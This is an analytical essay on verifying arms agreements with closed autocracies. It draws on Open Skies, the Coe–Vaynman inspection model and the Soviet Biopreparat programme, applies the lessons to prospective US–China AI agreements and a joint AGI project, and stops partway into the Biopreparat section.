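# Closed societies and asymmetric verification in cooperation with autocracies

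## What asymmetric verification means

In arms control, verification means finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement. Governments do this through any mix of intelligence, inspection, declarations and technical checks. Verification is asymmetric when one party's violations are much more likely to be discovered than the other's. This worry comes up most often about agreements between different kinds of regime. If a democracy and an autocracy promise each other not to build something in secret, one promise may be easier to check than the other.

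Many autocracies are closed societies, meaning that the state controls the press, restricts travel and contact, and leaves few independent groups able to expose what the government does. A secret programme in the Soviet Union faced far less scrutiny than one in the United States, which has to get past congressional committees, reporters, lawsuits and disgruntled employees. American officials knew this and sometimes signed treaties anyway. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency described the ban on biological weapons as difficult to verify, "particularly in countries with relatively closed societies", but judged the treaty worthwhile because the weapons seemed to be of little military use. The physicist Allan Krass reproduced that statement in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

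The same question now arises with artificial intelligence. The American and Chinese heads of state agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Nobody has yet had to verify compliance with an agreement to limit AI, so most of the evidence has to come from older agreements on other subjects.

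### How a violation comes to light

A state can watch another from outside without its permission, using satellites, signals interception and similar tools that diplomats call "national technical means". Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 authorise these tools and forbid the parties to interfere with them, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The tools still largely work on a closed society, since censorship doesn't hide a missile silo from a satellite, but the images are harder to interpret. An analyst who spots a large new building in Texas can look up the permits, the owner's accounts and the job advertisements, but may have only the satellite image of a similar building in a closed country.

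Spies and defectors can supply what the pictures lack. A closed society seriously limits this source, because foreigners cannot move about freely and the security services watch anyone who knows something worth telling. Some information still gets out, because secret police also give people reasons to leave, and some of those people take secrets with them. National intelligence matters even where an international inspectorate exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

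On-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors, requires the host's consent. It is the natural remedy for a difference in openness because a treaty can give both sides identical rights of access. Its weak point is that inspectors normally visit sites the state has declared, so they can miss undeclared sites, which are facilities that fall under the agreement but that the state has not reported. To address this, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice "challenge" inspections at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, but Scher observes that no member has ever requested one.

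Open states also dislike inspectors. Access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would want "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works". The Americans did propose intrusive inspection more often, in 20 of the 22 American proposals that Krass tallied, compared with 6 of the 9 Soviet ones. But each side made some of its offers expecting a refusal. Gerard Smith, who led the American team at SALT I, wrote that President Nixon had told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse.

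A closed society most weakens the remaining channel, societal verification, which is detection by a country's own citizens, such as whistleblowers, journalists, scientists and opposition politicians. The idea goes back to Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman in the late 1950s, and the fullest case for it comes from the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime atomic bomb project. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should make reporting a violation both a legal right and a civic duty. He cited a 1958 poll in six countries in which at least half of respondents in each country said they would report secret bomb-making. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84 per cent across all six countries, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else.

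All six countries were democracies, and Rotblat conceded the general view that citizens' reporting is likely to fail elsewhere. He qualified this, using Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his example. He argued that such a state could refuse the treaty, in which case everyone would know what to suspect and could impose sanctions. Or it could join and accept international monitoring offices on its soil, and then a handful of reports would be enough to start an investigation. This is too hopeful, because a law protecting informers gives little protection where the ruler controls the courts, and an Iraqi engineer seen walking into a monitoring office would have had reason to fear punishment outside the law.

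People drafting AI agreements have faced the same difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, asylum for whistleblowers, and interviews of AI staff in neutral places. It rates these measures as highly feasible within a year. That may be right about setting up the channels, but people in a closed state might not dare to use them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds that governments may regard rewards for whistleblowers as payments to their citizens to defect.

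Invented numbers can illustrate how much it matters to lose citizens as a source when the other channels still work. Suppose that in any year satellites, spies and inspectors each have a one-in-five chance of exposing a secret programme, and the country's own citizens have a one-in-two chance. If the channels are independent, the programme goes undetected with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.26, so the chance of exposure within a year is 74 per cent. If a closed society reduces the citizens' chance to one in twenty and the spies' to one in ten, the chance of exposure falls to 45 per cent. Over five years, however, it is 99.9 per cent in the open society and 95 per cent in the closed one.

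On these assumptions, a closed society mostly delays detection, which matters a great deal if the forbidden thing takes one year to build and much less if it takes ten. But the assumption that detection channels fail independently, of each other and from year to year, is doubtful. A state that is good at silencing engineers is probably also good at fooling satellites, and inspectors who don't hear about a site this year probably won't hear about it next year either. The more the channels fail together, the longer the gap in detection between open and closed states will last.

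### Krass's two asymmetries

Krass asked why verification preoccupied the Americans far more than the Soviets, even though Soviet leaders distrusted Washington at least as much as Washington distrusted them. He attributed this to two differences between the countries.

Intelligence was hard to gather in the Soviet Union's controlled society, where open sources contained almost nothing on military matters. Soviet analysts, by contrast, could read US budget documents, the Defense Secretary's annual report, congressional hearings, trade journals full of weapons advertising, and leaks in newspapers. Much of this material was wrong or slanted, but together it gave them a far better picture of the American military than Americans could get of the Soviet military from Soviet publications.

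Intelligence also played a different part in each side's domestic politics. In Moscow only a few people near the top needed reassurance, and they could agree among themselves to accept a risk. An American president needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and opponents who lost the argument inside the government could continue it in the press. During the fight over SALT II, Senators Henry Jackson, John Glenn and Howard Baker all raised the concern that the United States could no longer verify crucial provisions, because it had lost its listening posts in Iran and the Soviets were encrypting data from their missile tests.

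Krass thought the domestic difference was considerably more important. He saw intelligence gathering in a closed country as mainly a technical problem, expensive but manageable, and cited Colby in support. At a symposium in January 1983, Colby had granted that the Soviets had the easier job, but said that thirty years of work had allowed American intelligence to "penetrate the screen of secrecy the Soviets raise around these weapons and forces".

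This is good evidence about missiles, bombers and submarines, since Colby was in a position to know, but it is weaker evidence about secrecy in general. He was vouching for an organisation he had once run, and no agency can count the secrets it has failed to find. He was also speaking only about "these weapons and forces", the large, countable kind under discussion at a meeting on freezing nuclear arsenals. In those same years the Soviet Union was hiding a biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, behind civilian laboratories, in breach of the treaty that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had thought safe enough to sign.

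Krass's point about domestic politics still holds despite this objection, and it changes the opening question. The difference in intelligence affects how much evidence each side can get, while the difference in politics affects how much each side needs. Even if both sides could monitor each other equally well, the democracy would probably want more evidence, because its government has to persuade people who were not in the negotiations and who may want the treaty to fail. The nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s followed this pattern. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides haggled over how many inspections to allow each year. Moscow offered three, and Washington, which had once asked for twenty, came down to seven, but the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues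 that the final offers of three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than conclusions from seismology.

### Three views

Some people think it is unsafe to rely on agreements with closed states. In a related and academically respectable argument, the political scientist Charles Lipson argues in *Reliable Partners* that democracies keep durable bargains with one another partly because outsiders can see into their politics, which makes it hard for them to bluff or deceive. One might easily infer that a bargain with a closed state lacks this protection.

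David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, holds a much stronger version of this view. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that no arms agreement can serve both sides, because Russia and China want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve. He says the Soviets cheated while exploiting the American habit of complying, and that Russia has done little better. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank where he is vice president, has published the same argument about AI, that the rule of law would make Americans more or less obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. The institute's sister press published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026).

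Most of Trachtenberg's case concerns intentions rather than detection. The violations he cites were all discovered, so they count against the idea that closed states cheat unseen. They support a different complaint, that exposure did not stop the cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy's example of German evasion of the Versailles Treaty also fits the argument poorly. The evasion began in the 1920s under the Weimar Republic, which had elections and a lively press, and journalists exposed part of it.

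A more hopeful school holds that technical checks and inspection can make up for a society's lack of openness. Baker and colleagues give the most developed version of this argument for AI. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, any one of them could establish whether a state's large-scale AI work follows the rules, if fully built. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

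In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until much more research was done. The layers available at short notice were the human ones, and they warned that a violator could weaken these by using a small, well-vetted group under surveillance. A closed state is well placed to do this. So the technical substitute for an open society was still mostly a plan, and the interim measures depended on the openness that closed societies suppress.

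Regime type may matter less than what a state is hiding. A missile force needs silos, bases and flight tests, which are all visible from outside, whereas a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory whatever the regime. AI falls between the two. Scher thinks that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips, unlike training the largest systems.

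These views can all be partly true, but they predict different histories. If closedness is decisive, autocracies should have hidden large violations for years, with or without inspectors, and democracies that tried should have failed. If inspection can substitute for openness, whether violations were detected should have depended on how much access inspectors had. If what is being verified matters most, small and ambiguous programmes should have stayed hidden in both kinds of state, while big, distinctive ones should have been discovered in both.

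### Alongside a joint project and inside it

Some people would go further than mutual limits and have governments build the most powerful AI together. In a joint AGI project, several governments would together sponsor and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), uses a demanding definition of AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the people who now do them. A member could cheat on such a project in two quite different ways.

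It could run a covert parallel effort alongside the project. A covert parallel effort is any secret national programme run by a state that has agreed to work only through a shared one, or to stop. Members of MacAskill's project would promise to ban all frontier training runs (the training of the most advanced models) outside it, and a parallel effort would break that promise. The effort would need its own hidden chips and electricity, and possibly many staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, though they expect automation to reduce such numbers. Detecting such an effort is the traditional problem of finding an undeclared site, and every channel described above is relevant to it.

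A member can also cheat from inside the project by diverting what it produces, such as its methods or its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. The project has already done the training, so there may be no large secret facility to find, and satellites are little help in detecting a copied file. Protection has to come from the project's own security and from how it divides control. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and splitting them among the founding members, so that two-thirds of those members would have to agree before anyone could use the weights. It also suggests giving every founder's leadership a switch that can shut down the data centres.

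MacAskill designed those safeguards against the United States, which would hold a majority of the votes and half the data centres. Any member with enough access, democratic or not, could steal from inside the project. A closed society might have an advantage in its hold over the people it sends. An engineer with family at home may find it hard to refuse an order to bring something back, and even harder to report the order. Theft would also make a secret programme easier to hide, because a state with the project's methods or weights would need fewer chips and people to run its own.

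## Open Skies, 1955: why the Soviet Union refused aerial inspection

The simplest way for a closed state to keep its secrets is to refuse inspection. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their entire territory, a plan soon called Open Skies. The Soviet leaders refused, and many in the West concluded that they were hiding something dangerous. Later evidence suggests that they were mainly hiding how far behind the Soviet Union was.

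### The offer and the answers

Eisenhower made the offer on 21 July, at a summit in Geneva with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* contains the full text. The United States and the Soviet Union would each give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments, from beginning to end". Each would then provide facilities for the other's reconnaissance flights, whose crews could photograph whatever they chose and take the pictures home to study. The plan was meant to make a surprise attack harder to prepare, and it did not limit any weapons. Eisenhower presented it as a first step because the Americans had found no inspection method that could prove a country had given up its nuclear weapons.

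The idea came from the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel, a group of advisers who met in June 1955 and reported to Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's special assistants. The panel called for "free overflights of aircraft" and mutual inspection of military installations. Rockefeller discussed the proposal in Paris with several senior officials, including Admiral Arthur Radford and the disarmament adviser Harold Stassen, and on 19 July they recommended it to Eisenhower by telegram. The president and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, worked it into the speech. They gave the British, the French and most of their own delegation no more than a few hints of it.

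Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired that afternoon's session and said only that the leaders' frank statements would no doubt help in reaching a solution on disarmament. Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, gave the real answer at the buffet afterwards. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, took part in the conversation, and his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) described Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the flights would merely let each side's intelligence service confirm the fragments it already had, while leaving armaments as they were. Eisenhower remarked to Marshal Georgy Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime.

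A week later Eisenhower gave his advisers his own account, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). He said Khrushchev had called the plan impractical and mainly propaganda, and had asked him to accept a Soviet inspection plan of 10 May instead. Eisenhower said he had offered to accept the Soviet plan if the Soviets would accept his, but got no reply.

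The Soviet Union was willing to accept some inspection in 1955. Its plan would have put international control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields from the first stage of disarmament. Krass treats this as a major concession to Western demands, and the American delegate welcomed it as a reversal of the Soviet line. The United States nevertheless broke off the talks for a while, later withdrew its earlier positions, and offered Open Skies instead. The control posts would have let foreigners watch the places an army would pass through on its way to war, but learn much less about where the bombers were.

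Moscow took some months to refuse formally, according to an official American chronology put online by the advocacy group ICAAD. In November 1955 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that aerial photography might be considered at the concluding stage of disarmament. The United Nations voted on the matter in December, 56 to 7 in favour, and Bulganin sent Eisenhower a letter of refusal on 1 February 1956.

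### A closed state or a weaker one

On one reading, the Soviet Union refused because it valued secrecy for its own sake. Soviet negotiators had long held that inspecting a country's forces before it had disarmed was espionage. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet ambassador, compared American demands for control to an argument about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass notes that by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had come to consider itself the military equal of the United States, yet a Soviet military journal was still dismissing Western proposals for more transparency as "legitimized espionage".

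The other reading is that the Soviet Union, as the weaker state, was denying its rival a list of targets. Krass cites documents showing that by 1955 the United States had the weapons for a counterforce attack, which would aim to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used. It lacked accurate and complete information about where those forces were. The target list at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, was growing partly because poor intelligence encouraged "creative guesswork". Unrestricted aerial photography of the whole Soviet Union would have strengthened the weakest part of the American war plan.

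Khrushchev's son Sergei supports the second reading in a memoir, *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. By his account, Khrushchev worried that proof of Soviet weakness could encourage the West to attack with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev brought home from Geneva an American brochure advertising Open Skies. Its photographs, taken from six miles up, zoomed in from a whole city to a man reading a newspaper in his courtyard. Their quality convinced him that American planes must stay out. Sergei published this recollection long afterwards, but he had no obvious reason to invent a story that makes his father look weak.

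Democracies with a free press have also refused inspection to hide military weakness. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses cabinet papers to show that in the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections that would have supported limits on land and air forces. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how dangerously low its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

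Open Skies also favored the United States. Both sides would have had the same right to take photographs, but the Americans had much more to discover, because so much about their own forces was already in print. The CIA had noticed this difference in 1951, when it studied a possible census of both sides' forces. Coe and Vaynman report in the appendix to their article that the agency expected the United States to gain relatively more incidental information from inspections, such as economic conditions and standards of training, because Soviet society was closed. But it thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" on atomic research, where Soviet intelligence was then limited.

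A secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963 combined the two readings and ranked them. It attributed Soviet resistance to inspection mainly to the military risk that access to Soviet territory could reveal more targets and so improve an American first strike. It ranked second the leadership's dislike of having anyone on Soviet soil whom it did not control and whose job was to restrict what it could do. These were American guesses about Soviet motives, but the ranking fits 1955 well. The Soviet Union had just offered ground inspection, and in 1959 it accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had no forces to expose. Secrecy for its own sake better explains why the Soviets kept objecting after they had caught up with the United States.

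### Did Washington expect a refusal?

Krass notes that many people believe the Americans made the offer knowing that Moscow would reject it. Some thought so immediately. *IKE'S PROPOSAL*, a collection of press reactions that *Time* published that summer, includes a *Chicago Tribune* editorial saying that the plan "was put forward not to be accepted but to be rejected". The *Tribune* still disliked the plan, because it thought the photographs would give Soviet planners exactly what they needed for a surprise attack.

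The plan's origins lend some support to this suspicion. Ten days before the speech, Rockefeller completed a booklet for the president called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Dulles objected to the president getting such advice from outside his department, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955). In October 1956, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* described the American purpose as putting "maximum moral pressure on the Russians". Eisenhower reportedly said later that he had known the Soviets would never accept the plan.

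The private discussion a week after Geneva suggests that the offer was serious. Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat the plan as a propaganda stunt and wanted to send Moscow a note with further details, which Stassen's task force was already drafting. Eisenhower suggested pursuing the proposal even if that meant accepting some of the Soviet inspection ideas, and he later offered to accept Soviet ground teams in combination with air inspection. He also told the meeting that Khrushchev, at their second encounter, had complained in front of others that people at conferences always made proposals they knew would fail. Eisenhower said he had looked him in the eye and answered, "Take me up on my proposal."

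Washington most likely expected a refusal but would have welcomed an acceptance. In the same meeting Dulles advised waiting at least a month before criticising the Soviets for not accepting, which suggests he thought they wouldn't. The offer carried little risk for the Americans. Acceptance would bring them the target information and some protection against surprise attack, and refusal would make Moscow look like the obstacle to peace. They also had another way of getting the photographs, since Eisenhower had approved the development of the U-2, a spy plane built to fly above Soviet defences, in November 1954.

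### Coe and Vaynman's model

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have built a mathematical model that explains why a state might refuse inspection even when it has no broken promise to hide. In the model, state A does the monitoring and state B may arm. In each period they bargain over disputed issues worth a total of 1. A begins by either making an offer or taking some costly action, which could be war, limited strikes, sanctions or building up its own arms. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in new arms. If the investment succeeds, both states know at once. If it fails, A may detect the attempt. A never gets a false alarm.

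Without a deal, B arms whenever that looks worthwhile, and it stays closed. Coe and Vaynman stress that B stays closed because whatever A learns could help A in a conflict, not because B wants to hide its arming, which A already expects. This closely matches what happened at Geneva. Eisenhower's plan did not limit American forces, so it asked the Soviet Union to expose itself and offered little in return, as Khrushchev complained at the buffet. A state in that position would refuse whether or not it was cheating, so its refusal is poor evidence of cheating.

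A deal gives B a better share of whatever it and A are disputing, in return for B's promise not to arm. In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, B lets nobody in, and A relies on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. In an open deal, B also accepts some form of co-operative monitoring, such as inspectors, overflights or declarations.

A closed deal can work only if B would lose more by cheating than it would gain. The condition is

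δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

with the following symbols, and invented numbers to show how it behaves.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret investment produces the new arms | 0.1 |
| k | What one period of investment costs B | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | to be found |
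| W | What B can expect in total once it has the new arms | see next row |
| V | What B can expect in total if A catches and punishes it | W − V is 4 or 6 |
| S | The surplus: everything there is to share, minus what A and B would get between them if the deal collapsed | 1 |

The right-hand side is B's temptation. B pays k now, and with probability λ it gains W − V next period. The left-hand side is the most B can lose. A can reward B with at most the surplus S, since A would reject a deal that required it to give more. B forfeits the reward if the investment succeeds, because the new arms are then obvious, or if it fails and A notices.

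With these numbers, the left-hand side is 0.09 + 0.81τ. If successful cheating is worth 4, the right-hand side is 0.26, and A needs at least about a 21 per cent chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If it is worth 6, the right-hand side is 0.44, and A needs about a 43 per cent chance. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum chance of detection the transparency requirement.

These rates are lower than one might expect. At 21 per cent, a state that kept cheating until it succeeded or was caught would succeed about 35 per cent of the time. The deal would still deter cheating, because the prize is not worth the risk of losing the reward. If the prize is smaller than about 2.1, the deal needs no monitoring.

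But the model assumes that A punishes every violation it detects. Trachtenberg complained that exposing Soviet cheating did not stop it. Better satellites are of limited use if the government cannot decide how to respond to what they show. If A acts on only half of the violations it detects, the detection rates required double to about 42 and 86 per cent.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships through the Washington and London naval treaties, which had no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Aircraft and conscripts were harder to limit. Factories that made civilian planes, for example, could quickly switch to bombers. Limits on aircraft and conscripts would have required inspectors, which Britain refused to accept.

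Where outside monitoring is too weak, an open deal is the only possibility, and it has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement still applies, with a higher τ because B is now co-operating, and with W − V and S adjusted because A may be able to punish B more severely while it is exposed. The new condition, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement, is

1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V꜀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

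Wₒ is what A could get from a conflict started while B is open to inspection, and V꜀ is what B can expect once it has shut the inspectors out and the deal is over. The 1 at the start is the value of the current period, and 1/(1 − δ) is the total value of all periods, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. The left-hand side combines what A could get by exploiting the inspections with what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the two add up to more than there is to share, no division can keep both sides in the deal.

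In the example, suppose that without a deal A would get 8 of the 10 and B would get 1, with the rest lost in the conflict. If cheating is worth 4 to B, the security requirement allows inspections to raise A's prospects in a conflict from 8 to at most about 8.7. If cheating is worth 6, that limit falls to about 8.5. A larger gain from cheating therefore makes a deal harder to reach, because A needs to see more and B can safely show less.

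Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and detection would never have to be certain. In the example, B's gain has to be below 10, and even a gain of 10 would need a detection rate of only about 88 per cent. So in their theory, the fear of secret cheating prevents arms control only when the inspections needed to ease that fear would reveal too much to the inspecting side.

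### Why a controlled press makes the trade-off sharper

How much inspectors need to see depends on the weapon. A weapon that is small, quick to build or similar to a civilian product requires more intrusive inspection for the same chance of detection. For example, Coe and Vaynman write that warships should be easier to limit in a closed deal than cyber weapons of similar importance.

The damage inspectors do depends on what else they might learn. Coe and Vaynman compare two states. In one, a free press reports on economic, military and political affairs, and civilian firms run the sites to be inspected, so inspectors learn little that is not already public. In the other, the government controls the press, and the military runs the sites and also helps to keep the government in power. An inspector checking for one forbidden weapon there might also learn about the state's other weapons, its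 economy, corruption, or discontent among its officers. Some of this would interest domestic opponents at least as much as a foreign air force. Saddam Hussein's Iraq is their most extreme case, because the organisation hiding its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam.

A closed society therefore has trouble with both kinds of deal. Outsiders see less without its help, so a closed deal is less likely to satisfy them, and inspectors would reveal more, so an open deal is more dangerous to the government. Coe and Vaynman expect pairs of open states to reach arms control agreements more easily than other pairs of adversaries, but they leave testing that prediction to later work. Their historical cases do well what they were meant to do, which is show that the trade-off matters, but don't measure how much of it comes from regime type. The British cabinet papers are a reason not to assume that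 most of it does.

Krass thought domestic politics was a bigger obstacle than the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because the trade-off prevents negotiators from agreeing to enough inspection to satisfy them. That is persuasive for hawks who sincerely want more evidence, but it doesn't cover those who oppose the treaty itself and use verification as an excuse, of whom Krass thought there were plenty.

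### Looking without permission

After the refusal, the United States flew over Soviet territory without permission. A U-2 first flew over Moscow and Leningrad on 4 July 1956, at about 70,000 feet, according to the State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*. The CIA hoped that Soviet radar would miss the plane, but the radar detected it. Khrushchev heard about the flight that morning but did not mention it at the American embassy's holiday reception that day, where he drank to Eisenhower's health. Sergei Khrushchev recalls that his father hated to complain, because he imagined the Americans laughing at Soviet helplessness. Moscow sent a protest note, but neither government told the public.

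The flights showed that Soviet long-range bombers and missiles were less advanced than Washington had feared, which allowed the United States to avoid an immediate and costly build-up, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News. They therefore revealed at least part of the secret that Khrushchev had been protecting at Geneva. His fear of a first strike may still have been reasonable, because there were only about two dozen flights in four years, far fewer than Open Skies would have allowed, and they did not produce a complete list of targets. But his secrecy and his boasts about Soviet missiles had encouraged the Americans to arm against forces he did not have.

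The Soviet case fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that information exposed by monitoring cannot help the inspected state because the state would publish anything that helped it. The Soviet Union could not easily have done so. News of its weakness would have calmed the Americans but also made the country easier to coerce. The same photograph could reassure Washington about Soviet intentions and show it where to aim, and Khrushchev could not release the reassuring information without revealing the targets.

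On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, and its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, survived. The US government said that the plane had been studying the weather, until Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot. Eisenhower then took responsibility and argued that, without an Open Skies agreement, such flights were necessary for national defence. Khrushchev demanded an apology and walked out of a summit in Paris when he did not get one. Eisenhower had planned to propose there that the United Nations run aerial surveillance over any country willing to accept it. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*, written after the summit collapsed, recorded that Khrushchev still insisted on disarmament before inspection.

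By then the argument about aircraft was nearly over. The first American photographic satellite to return its film, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The Soviet Union at first called such satellites illegal spying, but it had its own from 1962 and dropped the objection in 1963. Each superpower could have deployed weapons against the other's satellites, but both mostly held back. American Heritage describes this as acceptance of Eisenhower's proposal in practice, without a formal agreement. SALT I gave the practice a legal basis in 1972.

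Several things had changed since 1955. The Soviets had no good way to stop American satellites, they benefited from their own, and their larger missile force made an American first strike less likely to succeed. Which of these mattered most is unclear. Together they suggest that Moscow could tolerate being observed once it was less vulnerable and the United States was equally exposed, even though Soviet society had hardly opened.

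Coe and Vaynman compare two negotiations to show how satellites helped arms control. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of certain missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspectors to check. The Soviets refused the inspectors, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept them either. SALT I succeeded with similar aims because satellites could replace the inspectors. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union had other reasons to reject a freeze in 1964, including that it was well behind in numbers. Satellites could reliably count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so SALT I limited launchers. Verifying what satellites could not see still required the other side's consent, which is why the later treaty on intermediate-range missiles, carried on mobile launchers, had to include inspectors.

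### The treaty of 1992

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up the Soviet Union. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki in March 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The treaty took effect in 2002 and grew to 34 members, which flew more than 1,500 missions over one another's territory.

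The rules of the 1992 Open Skies Treaty dealt with many of the worries of 1955. Each country had to accept a quota of flights. The visitors gave at least 72 hours' notice, flew unarmed, and carried the host's representatives. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry but poorer than the best spy satellites. Washington and Moscow therefore learned little from the flights that they could not learn from satellites. The flights were more useful to countries without their own satellites, and as a source of photographs that governments could show each other openly. Any member could buy copies.

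The low stakes made the treaty easy to accept and fairly easy to give up. Russia restricted the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and refused flights close to its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. In 2019 it turned down a request to fly over a large military exercise. The United States cited these restrictions when it announced its withdrawal in May 2020. The Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, added that Russia appeared to be using its photographs to pick out critical infrastructure in America and Europe for missile strikes. Khrushchev might have made much the same complaint about American bombers in 1955. The American withdrawal took effect in November 2020. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their photographs to Washington, did not get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021.

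## Biopreparat: a banned weapons programme run by a treaty member

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then ran the largest germ weapons programme in history, much of it behind a network of civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. The treaty had no inspectors for it to refuse, and a refusal would at least have warned other governments that it might have something to hide. Those governments had strong hints of a violation within about five years of the treaty taking effect, but they did not learn how big the programme was for almost fifteen years.

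### How the treaty lost its inspections

In November 1969 the United States announced it was giving up biological weapons, and by 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. Britain had already closed its programme and wanted a treaty to bind everyone else. Diplomats had always discussed biological weapons together with chemical ones, but the British draft dealt with them separately. It banned biological weapons and research on them, and it provided for on-site verification.

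The Soviet Union opposed the British plan until 1971, then changed its position and negotiated a final text with the United States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's (2014) testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, says the two superpowers dropped both the ban on research and the on-site provisions. Both governments accepted that text, so the Soviet Union was not solely responsible for the lack of inspectors. A member that suspected a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

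In Coe and Vaynman's terms this was a closed deal, and with so little monitoring it could work only if cheating was worth very little. Washington thought germ weapons met this condition, but Soviet leaders evidently disagreed. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of a weapons programme that dated from 1928. The Ministry of Defence was lukewarm, but several leading members of the Academy of Sciences had lobbied for the expansion. They told the Central Committee that molecular genetics could produce weapons that older methods could not, though they seem to have been at least as interested in getting money for molecular genetics.

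Governments signed the Convention on 10 April 1972. The next year the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. The Convention took effect in March 1975, and that June a Soviet representative told the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva that the country had none of the banned agents, weapons or equipment.

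### Forty thousand people

Biopreparat was the newest part of the programme. The ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health also had their own laboratories. Leitenberg estimates that the four organisations had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in total, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

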